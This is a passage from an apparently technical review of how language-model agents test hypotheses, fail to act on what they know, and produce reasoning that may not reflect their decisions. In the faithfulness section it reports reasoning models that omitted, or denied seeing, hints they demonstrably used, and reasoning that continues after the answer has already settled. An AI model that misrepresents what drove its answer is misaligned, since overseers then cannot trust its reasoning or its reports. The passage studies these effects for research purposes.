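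Jhaveri and colleagues tried two remedies from research on people. In "Think in opposites", they told the model to take a property of its last triple and build a new triple with the opposite property. In "Dual goal", they asked it to find two complementary rules, called DAX and MED, so that a triple that doesn't fit the first rule becomes an example of the second rather than just a failure. The table gives average success rates over 80 games per model.

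| Prompt | Six models with reasoning | Five models without |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42% | 19% |
| Think in opposites | 55% | 25% |
| Dual goal | 57% | 13% |

The headline improvement from 42% to 56% therefore applies to the models with reasoning. Most of the others did no better or worse with the dual-goal prompt, perhaps because they couldn't keep track of two rules without a chain of thought.

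Models with higher ratios also tended to succeed more often, but the ratio is not a direct measure of good testing. Switching on reasoning raised the success of all three Qwen3 models while lowering their ratios. As Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge, a test that agrees with the guess can still disprove it. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the hidden rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1, 3, 7 agrees with the guess and gets a "no". The hidden rules in their experiments were mostly broad, which makes contradicting tests more useful than they would be in general. Expected information gain avoids this problem because it depends on whether the remaining hypotheses predict different results. However, calculating it requires a list of those hypotheses.

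The prompts may have helped partly by making models reason for longer. Qwen3 8B wrote about twice as much per turn with the dual-goal prompt as with the standard one. But Qwen3 14B wrote almost the same amount with both, and its success still rose from 34% to 58% as its ratio doubled. A change in testing is therefore a plausible cause of much of the gain.

The researchers also trained Qwen3 models to imitate, without the "opposites" prompt, the tests the models had proposed with it. Success in the number game rose to about the same level as with the prompt. The trained models also improved on blicket tasks, though by less than with the prompt. The 8-billion-parameter model also got better at correcting its mistakes on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, solving 60% within six attempts, compared with 33% before training. The gain for the 32-billion-parameter model was small enough to be chance.

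### When the right hypothesis is missing

Good tests and sound inference still fail if the model's hypotheses don't include the true explanation. Alderete and colleagues at Amigo AI studied this by changing the rule of a blicket detector partway through the experiment. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 two kinds of outside support. One was a fixed four-stage plan: try single objects, try combinations, evaluate the hypotheses, and verify the best one. The other was a set of monitors run by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. When a rule that had worked for several trials stopped working, a monitor flagged an apparent rule change to the agent and added a stage for investigating it.

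Over 1,085 trials, the plan accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy by improving how the agent reasoned about the new rule. The monitors mainly kept the agent from committing too early to the old rule. Alderete and colleagues conclude that testing hypotheses and revising the set of hypotheses are separate abilities, and that support for one does not replace support for the other.

However, the designers had written the extra hypotheses in advance. The agent learned from a notification that the rule might have changed, so the experiment does not show that it could have thought of this itself. Other monitors suggested that the order of the objects mattered or that the machine worked only some of the time, but they did not reliably help in the experiments where these things were true.

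## Right answers followed by wrong actions

A model can collect good evidence, draw the right conclusion from it and still act wrongly. To detect this knowing-doing gap, researchers have to measure what a model knows separately from what it does. Some ask it general questions outside the task, some read the calculation it writes before acting, and others question it about its current situation. These measures can disagree about the same model, so a percentage for the gap means little without the study's definition of knowing.

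### Early evidence from games

Much of the early evidence came from games. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six games, from errands in a small grid to NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. GPT-4o often died in NetHack from eating rotten food, although it correctly called such food very dangerous when asked. Models could also answer questions about NetHack's rules and best strategies, but the best-scoring model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged only 1.5 out of 100 for progress in the game.

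Paglieri and colleagues count a model as knowing something if it answers a general question about it correctly. To use that knowledge in the game, the model also has to notice that the food in front of it is rotten. It sees only its latest 16 observations and has to choose an action straight away. The deaths show that GPT-4o didn't use what it knew, but they don't show whether it overlooked the food's condition or noticed it and ate anyway.

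Ruoss and colleagues reached the same diagnosis in LMAct, another benchmark from 2024. Schmied and colleagues report that in LMAct's text version of tic-tac-toe, the leading models of the time often barely beat an opponent that moved at random. Both benchmarks tested models now about two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

### Calculating UCB scores and ignoring them

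Schmied and colleagues considered these games too complex for measuring the gap precisely, so they used bandits instead. They told Gemma 2 27B to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate every arm's score and act on the scores. The model did this at each of 50 steps on 64 bandits. (The smaller Gemma 2 models struggled with the calculation.) A program extracted the scores from the model's text and compared them with the true scores. If both ranked the same arm highest, the reasoning counted as correct, even if the model's numbers were slightly off.

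An action counted as optimal if it had the highest UCB score of all the arms, as greedy if it had the highest score only among the arms already tried, and as "other" in all remaining cases.

According to the main text, the model's reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but even then it often chose the greedy action (58%) over the optimal one (21%). This wording suggests that 58% and 21% are shares of the correct cases, but in the introduction the greedy share of those cases is 64%. The figure in the ICLR 2026 version resolves this discrepancy.

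| Reasoning | Greedy action | Optimal action | Other action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% | 90.3% |
| Incorrect | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The six cells add up to about 100%, so each is a share of all steps. Of the steps with correct reasoning, 58.1/90.3, or 64%, ended in a greedy action, 24% in an optimal one and 12% in something else. The introduction therefore has the right figure for the correct cases. (The share of correct reasoning varies too, from 87% in the main text and 89% in the appendix to 90.3% in the figure.)

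The definition of a greedy action narrows what the test measures. UCB gives untried arms an infinite score, so the top arm is an untried one until the model has tried them all. After that, the best tried arm is the best arm overall, and choosing it counts as optimal. Greedy actions can therefore occur only while some arm is untried. They make up 65% of all steps, so the average run must have had an untried arm for at least 33 of its 50 steps. The model's main error was not trying a new arm, and a run that stays stuck adds another mismatch at every step. To count as knowing the right answer in these steps, the model seems to need only to write that an untried arm has an infinite score, which is a fairly low standard.

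Still, this is unusually direct evidence of a gap, because the scores were in the model's own text when it chose. The model probably did not misunderstand the instructions, since results stayed similar when Schmied and colleagues tried several stronger prompts, including one explaining that an arm with an infinite score is always better. The model picked the optimal arm more often after correct reasoning (24% of steps) than after incorrect reasoning (6%), but the steps it reasoned about correctly may have been easier. To find out whether the written scores influenced the action, researchers have to edit the reasoning or examine the model's internal activity, as the next section describes.

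### Listing the right tools and using others

An agent with access to tools such as a search engine has to judge which parts of a task need them. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, compared this judgement with what 18 models then did. Of their 1,076 tasks, 310 needed external tools throughout, 398 needed none, and 368 were a mixture. In one run, the model had to list the tools it would need without using any. In another, it worked on the task freely while the researchers recorded which tools it used. Their directional gap compares the two kinds of mismatch:

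$$\text{Gap} = P(\text{list right, use wrong}) - P(\text{list wrong, use right})$$

A positive gap means the model's stated judgement is better than its behaviour. The table gives the gap in percentage points for five of the models.

| Model | Tools needed | Mixed tasks | No tools needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, standard | +42.6 | −4.4 | −37.2 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | +2.0 | −9.2 | +6.3 |
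| DeepSeek-R1 | +44.5 | +25.3 | +10.3 |
| GPT-5 | +15.8 | +72.6 | +35.7 |
| GPT-4o | +18.4 | 0.0 | −22.1 |

The gap fell from 42.6 points in the standard version of Qwen3 to 2.0 in the reasoning version, a real improvement on tasks that need tools. The standard version listed the right tools but used them wrongly in 44% of these tasks, compared with 4% for the reasoning version, and the rate of successful tasks rose from 64% to 98%. The reasoning version's percentages fit 255 tasks rather than 310, but even if it had failed to act on a correct list in all 55 missing tasks, its gap would be only about 19 points. However, reasoning models don't always use the tools they have correctly listed. DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model, and its gap was larger than that of the standard Qwen3.

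A model can also perform poorly with a gap near zero, because the two kinds of mismatch cancel out. On mixed tasks, each kind occurred in 4.9% of GPT-4o's attempts, so the gap was zero. GPT-4o got both the list and the tools wrong in 89% of the tasks.

GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern on mixed tasks. It listed the right tools in 82% of them but used the right set in only 9%. It still completed 63% of the tasks, so most of its departures from the right set did not harm the result. On tasks that needed no tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning used tools in 42% of cases after correctly judging that it needed none, and it still solved 96% of the tasks. An unnecessary search takes time and money, but it can also be a sensible way to check a fact when the model's confidence is only moderate. A model that uses a tool after reporting that it could manage without one hasn't necessarily acted against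 its own judgement.

### What 85% of errors after correct reading means

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models about the facts of a situation as well as the tools it calls for. They mainly studied "System One" models, which choose from a list of actions in a single pass and write no text. These models are fast and cheap to run, but they leave no reasoning to examine after a wrong choice.

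Each test state contained a goal, the history so far, any rules and every action the agent could take. Most states came from the text simulators ALFWorld, BabyAI and TextWorld, and the others came from customer service, tool use, web browsing and coding. The researchers asked the model which action to take next. They also gave it probes, their term for factual questions about the same state, such as whether the last action had worked or what the agent was carrying. The model answered each question without seeing its answers to the others. The researchers used 19,663 states to test 17 fast systems and, for comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering.

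The study's main finding is that most wrong actions follow a correct reading of the state. For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions occurred in states about which the system had answered every factual question correctly. The table shows five systems, including the commercial System One model JEV and two others built for the same use, Eikos-27B and Torchcast-27B. The error rates are calculated from the published accuracies.

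| System | States with all facts right | Errors with all facts right | Error rate, all facts right | Error rate, some fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 85% | 10.5% | 29.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89% | 81% | 17.2% | 32.2% |
| Eikos-27B | 85% | 78% | 18.7% | 30.5% |
| JEV | 83% | 73% | 20.8% | 38.1% |
| Torchcast-27B | 86% | 79% | 29.5% | 48.3% |

GPT-6.1 answered every factual question correctly on 94% of states. If its errors were unrelated to misreading, about 94% of them would fall on those states too. The actual share is 85%, because the model is almost three times as likely to err after misreading something. All 15 systems that chose correctly more than half the time were also more likely to err after a misreading, to varying degrees. So the headline figure mostly reflects how rarely good systems misread the facts.

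Li, Krishnan and Padman also report that the share of errors in which a model reads right and acts wrong grows with accuracy, and they call this the characteristic failure of strong models. It makes up more of the errors that strong models still make, but they don't make it more often. GPT-6.1 made it on 9.9% of all states, a lower rate than any of the 14 fast systems with accuracy above 50%, which ranged from about 15% to 28%.

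Reading these particular facts better would help GPT-6.1 very little. If it had acted as well after misreading a fact as it did after reading everything correctly, its overall error rate would have fallen from 11.6% to 10.5%.

Many of the remaining "wrong" actions were as good as the listed answers when the researchers calculated the consequences of each choice in the simulators. This was true of 34% of GPT-6.1's errors after a correct reading in ALFWorld, 64% in BabyAI and 96% in TextWorld. In customer service, GPT-6.1 often replied to the user or checked a record again when the answer key called for an action the user had typically just confirmed. These two responses accounted for most of its errors in such cases, although they may reflect caution more than bad judgement.

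Errors after a correct reading also tended to do less damage. Across the fast systems in TextWorld, 6% of these errors made the task impossible to finish, compared with 20% of errors after a misreading. ALFWorld was an exception, because most errors of both kinds did little damage there.

On 141 states, all 14 of those fast systems answered every factual question correctly and then chose the wrong action. Chance would predict no such overlap, and Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that something about these states causes the errors. Six of the 14 systems use the same underlying model, Qwen3.8-27B, which may add to the overlap. But GPT-6.1 chose correctly on only 40% of the 141 states, so the difficulty isn't limited to fast systems. The states may require a plan that the systems can't make, or depend on a fact that the questions didn't cover.

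### When the measured facts are enough to decide

A wrong action after correct answers is evidence of a faulty decision only if the answers cover everything the decision depends on. Suppose the probe questions cover what the agent is holding and whether its last action worked. The correct answers could be "nothing" and "yes" whether the mug it needs is on the table or in the fridge. A model could therefore answer both questions correctly and still go to the wrong place because it misread where the mug was.

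Li, Krishnan and Padman therefore give a test for the probes that doesn't involve any model. Let $S$ be a group of states with the same rules and goal and the same correct answers to the probes, and let $G(s)$ be the set of right actions in state $s$. The probes are sufficient for the group if at least one action is right in every state:

$$\bigcap_{s \in S} G(s) \neq \emptyset$$

Comparing states in pairs isn't enough to show that one action is right in all of them. If the right actions are $\{a,b\}$ in one state, $\{b,c\}$ in another and $\{a,c\}$ in a third, every pair of states shares a right action, but no action is right in all three.

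Probes on realistic states often can't pass this test, so the researchers generated 1,200 states and required their probes to pass it. Each state contained an ordered list of four rules and a default action, and the model had to apply the first rule whose condition held. A history of events established eight yes-or-no facts. Four determined which rule applied, and the other four were distractors, each suggesting an action outside the rules. The table gives the share of correct actions for each set of information the model received. In the last column, that information included the model's own answers to the probes, which it had given separately.

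| System | History only | History and irrelevant facts | Facts only | History and own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1% | 75.1% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 70.5% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 79.2% | 75.7% | 100% | 93.7% |
| Vega-27B | 69.1% | 52.0% | 91.8% | 89.0% |
| SimpleJev-27B | 55.1% | 45.1% | 100% | 82.7% |

JEV and Qwen3.8-27B could find the facts in the history and could apply the rules to a list of facts, but their accuracy fell by about 20 points when they had to do both at once. Almost all of their errors came after they had correctly answered questions about the four facts that mattered. Giving the models their own answers improved their accuracy, and extra text doesn't explain this gain, because adding a list of irrelevant facts lowered accuracy. A program that applied the rules to the models' answers did even better, with 96.5% to 100% correct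 for four systems, but this works only because the rules are explicit enough to program.

In 125 of its 251 errors, JEV acted on a true fact but ignored the order of the rules. For example, if one rule says to refuse returns after 90 days and a later rule says to replace damaged items, a model makes this error when it replaces a damaged item returned after 100 days. In another 103 errors, JEV acted on a distractor, and in the remaining 23 it took the default action although a rule applied. Placing the important events at the end of the history raised its accuracy by about eight points, and removing the distractors helped about as much, but only a summary of the facts in one place brought it close to a perfect score. For Clef, another System One model, removing the distractors alone raised accuracy by 33 points, to 92%. Clef's main problem was therefore that it chose wrong actions based on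 irrelevant facts.

These models "know" a fact in that they can retrieve it when asked. Each probe gives the model a full pass to look up one fact. The decision requires it to look up four facts and apply the rules in order, in a single pass and without writing anything down, so it may never have had all four facts available at once. Gemma 2 27B is a clearer case of acting against a known answer, because it had written out the UCB scores before it chose.

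Not every model fails to combine facts, either. Gemma 4 31B chose correctly from the history 99.1% of the time, although 81% of its errors on the main benchmark came after it had read the facts correctly. Those errors must have another cause, at least where the rules are no harder than these. GPT-6.1, the reasoning model, chose correctly 92.8% of the time, but only 26 of its 86 errors (30%) followed correct answers about all four relevant facts. In most of the others, it applied a rule whose condition was false. Its errors on the states where the diagnosis is most reliable therefore came mainly from misreading, contrary to the headline figure of 85%.

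A test with customer-service policies suggests that the gap also occurs on more realistic material. The researchers changed one field in a customer record so that the policy required a different action. JEV, Clef, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B answered every probe about the changed records correctly. But across 83 matched cases, their rates of switching to a different action ranged from only 22% (Clef) to 57% (Qwen3.8-27B). Eikos-27B did better, at 72%, and never switched after an irrelevant change.

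### When the missing piece is the next sub-goal

On realistic states, reminding a model of the facts helped much less. Li, Krishnan and Padman gave models the correct answers to the original probes on 2,783 states. Most of the fast systems gained only 3 to 7 points, and GPT-6.1 gained 1.3. Listing the questions without answers produced part of this gain. The original probes tested reading and didn't cover everything a decision needs.

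The researchers then listed what a planner would need to know in each of 644 states from ALFWorld's household tasks: where the agent had seen each needed object, whether it had already cleaned or heated the object it held, and which places it had not yet visited. They also named the next sub-goal, such as searching for an object, picking it up or taking it to an appliance.

JEV chose correctly on 71.6% of these states without help. Giving it the list of facts added 5.3 points, giving it the sub-goal added 16.3, and giving it both raised accuracy to 92.9%. When asked for the sub-goal, JEV got it right only 66.8% of the time. In 41% of its 183 errors without help, it had every fact right but the sub-goal wrong. In another 37%, it got the facts and the sub-goal right and then chose an action that didn't fit. The second group matches the usual idea of a knowing-doing gap much better than the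 first. The gain from naming the sub-goal should be treated with some caution, because the sub-goal gives the model part of the decision. For example, telling an agent to put an object down rules out most of the actions on its list.

Some failures to explore may also happen because the model doesn't act on what it knows. In ALFWorld states where the agent had not yet found the object it needed, JEV's accuracy fell from 72% to 48% once the history was longer than seven steps. Li, Krishnan and Padman attribute this drop to the difficulty of keeping track of which places the agent has searched. But on the 644 states, JEV correctly answered 99.7% of questions about whether it had visited a particular place. It seems able to report individual visits, so the harder part may be using all of them together to choose somewhere new.

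Adding correct facts to the prompt sometimes lowered accuracy. In some states, the agent had seen one of the objects it needed but not another. When the prompt included the facts, which listed unvisited places, Gemma 4 31B tended to search those places instead of fetching the object it had seen. Its accuracy on these states fell from 66% to 34%.

The sub-goal question was a poor measure of what the strongest model, GPT-6.1, knew. It named the benchmark's sub-goal correctly in only 35% of states but chose the right action in 95%. Clef named the sub-goal correctly in 89% of states and gained nothing when the prompt included its own answers. Li, Krishnan and Padman infer that GPT-6.1's decisions don't depend on the sub-goal as the benchmark defines it.

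## Unfaithful reasoning or failed action selection

When Gemma 2 27B computed the correct UCB scores and then pressed a greedy button, the scores may have had no effect on its choice. If so, it would have pressed the same button whatever it had written, and its reasoning was unfaithful because it did not reflect the computation behind the action. Alternatively, the scores may have had some influence but been outweighed at the last step by a stronger tendency, such as favoring buttons that had already given rewards. In that case, the failure was in action selection. If the reasoning was unfaithful, improving it would not improve the choice, and reading it would do little to help people predict the agent's next action.

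*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) contrasts "think-then-act", where a model writes its reasoning before deciding, with "decide-then-explain", where it explains a decision it has already made. An explanation written after the decision can't have affected it, but reasoning written before, as Gemma's was, may or may not have. Researchers therefore change the reasoning and check whether the action changes too.

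| Change to the reasoning | If the text never drove the action | If the last step failed |
|---|---|---|
| Edit its conclusion | Same action | Action often follows the edit, unless another pull is stronger |
| Cut it short | Same action at every cut | Preferred action changes as the text grows |
| Swap in reasoning from another situation | Action fits the original situation | Action often fits the imported reasoning |

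If a model's action changes when its written reasoning changes, the reasoning influences the action. This does not show that action selection failed, because the model may just be following bad reasoning. To show that action selection failed, researchers also need cases where the reasoning reaches the right conclusion but the model takes a different action.

### Early tests of faithfulness

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment from the same year in which Turpin and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt that nudged the model towards a particular answer. The model gave that answer, but its chain of thought explained it differently and did not mention the examples. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), Chen and colleagues later found reasoning models that denied seeing a hint they had demonstrably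 used.

An explanation that doesn't mention a hint in the prompt is incomplete, but it may still have shaped the answer. A biased prompt could lead to a biased argument, which could then lead to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. One of its tests replaces the reasoning with three dots and counts the original reasoning as faithful if the answer changes.

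Lanham and colleagues had introduced that test along with three others. They altered a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning on eight multiple-choice tasks by cutting it off after each sentence, inserting a mistake, rewording it, or replacing it with dots. In one problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and the model correctly calculated that 7.2% of all people own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%.

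Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems but less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not raise accuracy, and rewording it hardly affected accuracy, so any benefit came from the content of the reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did, probably because the larger model could already answer more of the questions without reasoning.

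### Reasoning written after the answer has settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a reasoning model's answer becomes predictable. They worked mainly with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B and compared three ways of predicting the answer from part of the reasoning. The first was an activation probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity (unlike the probes in the previous section, which were questions). The second was to make the model answer immediately. The third was a monitor, a separate language model that read the text and judged whether the reasoning model had committed to an answer.

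On MMLU-Redux, a test of mostly factual knowledge, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor could not identify the answer until later. The researchers call this reasoning performative, because the model keeps writing as if the answer were still undetermined. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three predictors were much less accurate at first and improved together, most clearly for DeepSeek-R1, so the reasoning there seems to have helped the model reach its answer.

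Signs of doubt in the text also partly reflected real uncertainty. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realizations appeared about twice as often per step in DeepSeek-R1's less certain MMLU responses as in those where the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when these remarks appeared and when the probe's prediction shifted.

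In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tried to find the point in a model's reasoning where its answer settles. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. The boundary came after an average of 13% to 23% of the reasoning for Google's Gemma 4 26B, depending on the task, and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.

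They then corrupted some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025 mathematics problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed a fifth of those after it. The setup somewhat favours a higher figure for the later text, because those runs kept the earlier text intact, while runs with corrupted earlier text ended at the boundary. When they changed half of the later numbers, 28% of the answers changed, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reasoning after the boundary has little or no influence on the answer.

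Scalena and colleagues also excluded every problem that the model could solve without reasoning, so their results can't show how often reasoning contributes nothing to the answer from the start. Neither study tested agents acting in an environment, where the result of one action changes the next decision.

### Splitting regret into belief and action

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) applies similar methods to an agent. The model, gpt-oss-20b, has to collect a key, open a locked door and reach a goal on a 9-by-9 grid. At each step, its input shows the whole grid and whether the agent holds the key, but includes no record of earlier steps. The model writes its reasoning and moves left, right, up or down. The 200 runs contain 3,194 decisions.

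The researchers wanted to know whether the model made a bad move because it had a wrong belief about the current state or because it failed to act on its belief. They used activation probes to estimate its beliefs about the agent's position, the key and the door. They estimated what the model valued with inverse reinforcement learning, which assigns a value to each possible next state and adjusts these values until the moves the model tends to make are the high-valued ones.

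Let $q(s)$ be the estimated probability that the agent is in state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the estimated value of the state that action $a$ leads to. The expected regret of the chosen action $a_t$ is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\left[\max_a Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\left[Q(s,a_t)\right]$$

Regret here concerns a single move and the values estimated for the model, not the true payoffs of a bandit. The formula compares the move with the best one in each possible state. That standard is too strict for an agent that doesn't know which state it is in and has to pick one action for all of them. The best it can do is $\max_a \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}[Q(s,a)]$. Adding and subtracting this term splits the regret in two:

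$$R = \max_a \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}[Q(s,a_t)]$$

$$I = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\left[\max_a Q(s,a)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}[Q(s,a)]$$

so that $\Delta = R + I$. The belief-action gap $R$ is the expected value lost by not taking the best action under the estimated beliefs. The value of perfect information $I$ is what the agent would gain by learning the true state before it moved.

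Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.8 to a state where UP is right and 0.2 to a state where RIGHT is right. A right move is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. UP then has an expected value of 0.8 and RIGHT 0.2. If the agent goes RIGHT, the two parts are

$$R = 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6 \qquad I = 1 - 0.8 = 0.2$$

and the regret is 0.8. If it goes UP, $R$ is 0 and only the 0.2 remains. The agent may still be wrong, but it has acted consistently with its belief.

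### Why the gap fell after reasoning

Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities for the action the model chose when forced to act directly from the prompt and for the action it took after reasoning. The table gives the averages, including those for a separate set of decisions in states the probes were not trained on.

| Quantity | All decisions, before | All decisions, after | Unseen states, before | Unseen states, after |
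|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Entropy of the estimated belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

The gap fell by 43% across all decisions, although the estimated beliefs became less certain. The researchers conclude that reasoning made actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

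But a less certain belief can shrink the gap by itself. In the example above, suppose the belief shifts from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent still goes RIGHT. $R$ falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and $I$ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, although the agent's action is the same. The measured $R$ and $I$ moved in the same directions. The probes found the exact position in 34.8% of unseen states before reasoning and 13.1% after it. The model can read its position off the grid at any time, so this drop may reflect what the last few words of the reasoning encode more than what the model knows.

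The estimated values are also rough. They predicted 29.2% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for a random guess among four moves. Some of the measured gap must therefore come from errors in the values. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the gap's sizes before and after reasoning are not strictly comparable. The gap still shrank after reasoning when they varied a parameter of the fit, and when they kept only decisions where every probe was correct about the state. These results are reasonable evidence that reasoning brings actions closer to some consistent preference, but weak evidence of how large the gap is.

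### How a move takes shape

To track individual decisions, the researchers stopped gpt-oss-20b at up to 80 points in its reasoning and forced it to choose a move. Across 1,276 decisions, the average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. They define commitment as the point after which the preferred move no longer changes. In half of the decisions, the model had committed by 49% of the way through its reasoning, so about half of a typical trace came after the choice was stable.

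The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it committed to one, so it had not simply decided at the start. Its confidence rose gradually, unlike the single jumps in the mathematics problems. The preference settled a median of 523 tokens before the model announced the move in its text. Part of that gap comes from how an announcement is defined, since one counts only if no later sentence mentions a different move.

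The model's preferred move usually changed without any change in which facts it got right. At many points in the reasoning, Okcu and colleagues also asked the model whether each of the four neighbouring cells was a wall, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Across 682 changes of preferred move, an answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right only 14 times. In 66 of 161 changes from a good move to a worse one, all six answers were right before and after. This looks like failed action selection, but the six facts don't show which route to the goal is shorter, and the model may also have failed to combine them, as the System One models did.

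The clearest mismatch between report and action is a move into a wall, because knowing that the direction is blocked is enough to reject the move. In three decisions, gpt-oss-20b chose a blocked direction even though it correctly reported that the direction was blocked. Three cases show that this can happen but are too few to show how often. The model also gave its reports in separate passes, so it may not have used that fact when it chose the move.

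### Rewriting the reasoning

To test the text's influence directly, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that the imported reasoning had originally led to, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move originally chosen for the prompt. These results held whether the imported text was the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the original reasoning. The strong effect at 10% is surprising because the eventual move normally had a probability of about 0.35 that early, so the pairs may not be typical. Imported reasoning can also misdescribe the agent's position, so the model may have chosen a move that was sensible for the position described but not for the actual one.

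The researchers added one sentence saying that, on a second look at the grid, the correct move was the model's current second choice. The model switched to that move every time when the probability of its eventual action had been below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when it had been 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. The test shows how much the text can influence a choice, but it probably overstates the effect of ordinary reasoning, because the model had to answer immediately after reading the suggested move and had no chance to reject it.

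Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, found the same dependence in a task where the state keeps changing. Their agent has to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. When a background event switches a file's lock, the agent is told about the switch but not whether the lock is now on or off. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% with reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with dots of the same length did not reproduce the benefit, and neither did providing an accurate table of every lock, so having the facts wasn't enough for a safe action. When they swapped in reasoning written for a history with one lock reversed, the agent followed that reasoning rather than its own history.

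In many of the remaining errors, the action matched the reasoning, but the reasoning was wrong. In one test, the agent correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and an event later locked it. Qwen3-8B moved the file anyway in 21 of 75 cases, and in all 21 its reasoning had concluded that the file was still unlocked.

### Editing the model's internal activity

Changing the activity inside gpt-oss-20b had much less effect than changing its text. Okcu and colleagues intervened on about the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a classifier could predict fairly well how decided the model was. Steering, which adds a direction associated with a particular move to the model's activity, produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction of equal strength. Replacing the activity at all 12 tokens with activity from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases.

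This result illustrates a general limit of activation probes. A classifier can decode information from a model's activity even if the model doesn't use that information. But the low success rate doesn't prove that the activity was unused. The researchers tested only some layers and directions, and they didn't show that their method could succeed by testing it on a direction already known to work in this model. The model could also still draw on the rest of its reasoning, typically well over a thousand tokens, which the edits left in place.

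Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with decisions about whether to call an external tool. In Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a probe could predict the decision with high accuracy before the model generated any text. At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, while steering along an unrelated direction reversed none. The model then often justified the new choice in its reasoning. When asked to play a song with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B originally declined. After steering, it argued that it should set the volume to 100.

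Esakkiraja and colleagues take this as evidence that models can encode a choice before they deliberate. But a probe might be detecting whether the prompt offers a suitable tool, which would predict the decision even if the model had not yet made it. The steering also continued while the model wrote, so it could have changed the action by changing the reasoning. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with reasoning switched on than off, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the reasoning only justified a decision already made.

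Two other results suggest that reasoning models often decide later than this. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that steering ordinary chat models before they reasoned often flipped their answers but had a negligible effect on gpt-oss-20b. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model has to decide whether to intervene. A probe could predict the decision almost perfectly from the end of the prompt when reasoning was off, but when it was on, the probe did little better than a text-only prediction until near the end of the reasoning.

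### Which explanation fits

The experiments with swapped and edited reasoning show that reasoning text can drive action, at least for gpt-oss-20b on the grid and the Qwen models with the locked files. It is more plausible that the text has no influence when the model can answer immediately, as on the factual questions of MMLU-Redux. Poor use of available facts better explains the wall collisions and the failures with an accurate lock table, although the lock failures occurred without any reasoning at the moment of action.

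Both explanations can hold for one model, and even within one decision. The first half of a trace may form the preference while much of the second half adds little. The injected sentences suggest how a right conclusion could then fail to produce the right action. When gpt-oss-20b already strongly preferred a move, it kept to something other than the move named in the sentence in 37.5% of cases. Written conclusions had influence, but they competed with a preference that was sometimes stronger. (Resisting was often sensible here, since the sentence could recommend a worse move.)

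Either explanation could account for Gemma 2 27B's greedy choices, because Schmied and colleagues did not alter the written UCB scores. Suppose someone changed the scores so that a different button had the highest one. If the model's choice never changed, that would point to unfaithful reasoning. If its choice sometimes changed, but less often when the button with the new highest score was untried, that would point to failed selection.

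## Prompts, summaries and search procedures that add exploration

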